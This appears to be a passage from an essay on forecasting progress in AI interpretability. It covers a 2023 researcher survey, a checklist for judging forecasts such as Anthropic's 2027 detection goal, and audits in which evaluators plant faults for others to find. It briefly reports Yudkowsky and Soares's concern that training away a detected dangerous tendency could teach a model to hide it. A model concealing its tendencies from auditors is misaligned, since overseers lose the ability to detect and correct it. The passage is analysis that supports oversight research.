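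Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against one particular way of reaching the explanation marker. They would rather study patterns spread across a whole network, as a linear probe does. Such methods could achieve detection without explaining the parts, just as engineers used pressure tests to find weak boilers without a theory of cracks. So someone could accept their argument and still expect Amodei to win his bet.

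Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that even detecting a dangerous tendency in a model would be enough. The developer may not know how to build a model without it, and training the model until the tendency is no longer detected could teach it to hide the tendency. They support interpretability research but think it is far behind what safety would require.

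None of the five markers covers repair, so a forecast of detection could come true without making anyone safer. Wheeler's diagnosis at Hanford, for example, would have been of little use without the spare fuel tubes. Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of catastrophe depends on much more than the speed of a diagnostic science, and the historical lags cannot show whether it is correct.

### What AI researchers expected for 2028

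In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To count, the AI had to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. Most of those who answered thought this unlikely, and only 20 per cent gave it better than even odds, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues.

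The question is closest to the explanation marker, but it is harder in one respect because ordinary users would have to get the true reasons from the system itself. A laboratory could trace a decision correctly with its own tools and still not meet that definition. The 20 per cent is the share of researchers who thought success more likely than failure, and the average probability they assigned to success could be higher or lower.

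Even so, the answers point the same way as the historical cases, which imply a 5 per cent chance of prediction by the end of 2028, or 7 per cent on the middle estimate. The survey predates natural language autoencoders and Anthropic's work on tracing circuits, so researchers might answer differently now.

### A checklist for the next forecast

A forecast is easier to judge if it states five things in advance. The last column applies them to Anthropic's goal for 2027.

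| Item | What the forecast should state | Anthropic's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Which of the five stages researchers will reach | Detection |
| Date | The last day on which success counts | "By 2027", which could mean the start or the end of the year |
| Miss rate | The share of faults that auditors may miss, and how they will measure it | "Most" problems found, with no method of counting them |
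| Model generation | Which models the result must cover, and whether it must hold for their successors | Not stated |
| Verification | Who runs the test and who can publish the result | Not stated |

A forecast needs a false-alarm rate as well as a miss rate, because a detector that flags every model misses nothing. It also needs to name a model generation, or the forecaster could declare success on a system that nobody uses any more.

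Companies have more reason to leave verification vague than any other item. As Ball points out, Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic is "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in its risk reports. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies who could publish findings without the company's editorial control. These evaluators could also plant the faults, or choose someone else to do it, so that the people searching would not know how many faults there were.

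The following forecast passes all five checks. By 31 December 2031, outside evaluators using interpretability will show with 95 per cent confidence that they find at least 90 per cent of the faults a separate team has planted in leading models released that year, while raising false alarms on no more than one sound model in ten. The unadjusted record puts the chance of prediction by that date at about 5 to 20 per cent, which suggests that this forecast is no more likely than that to come true.
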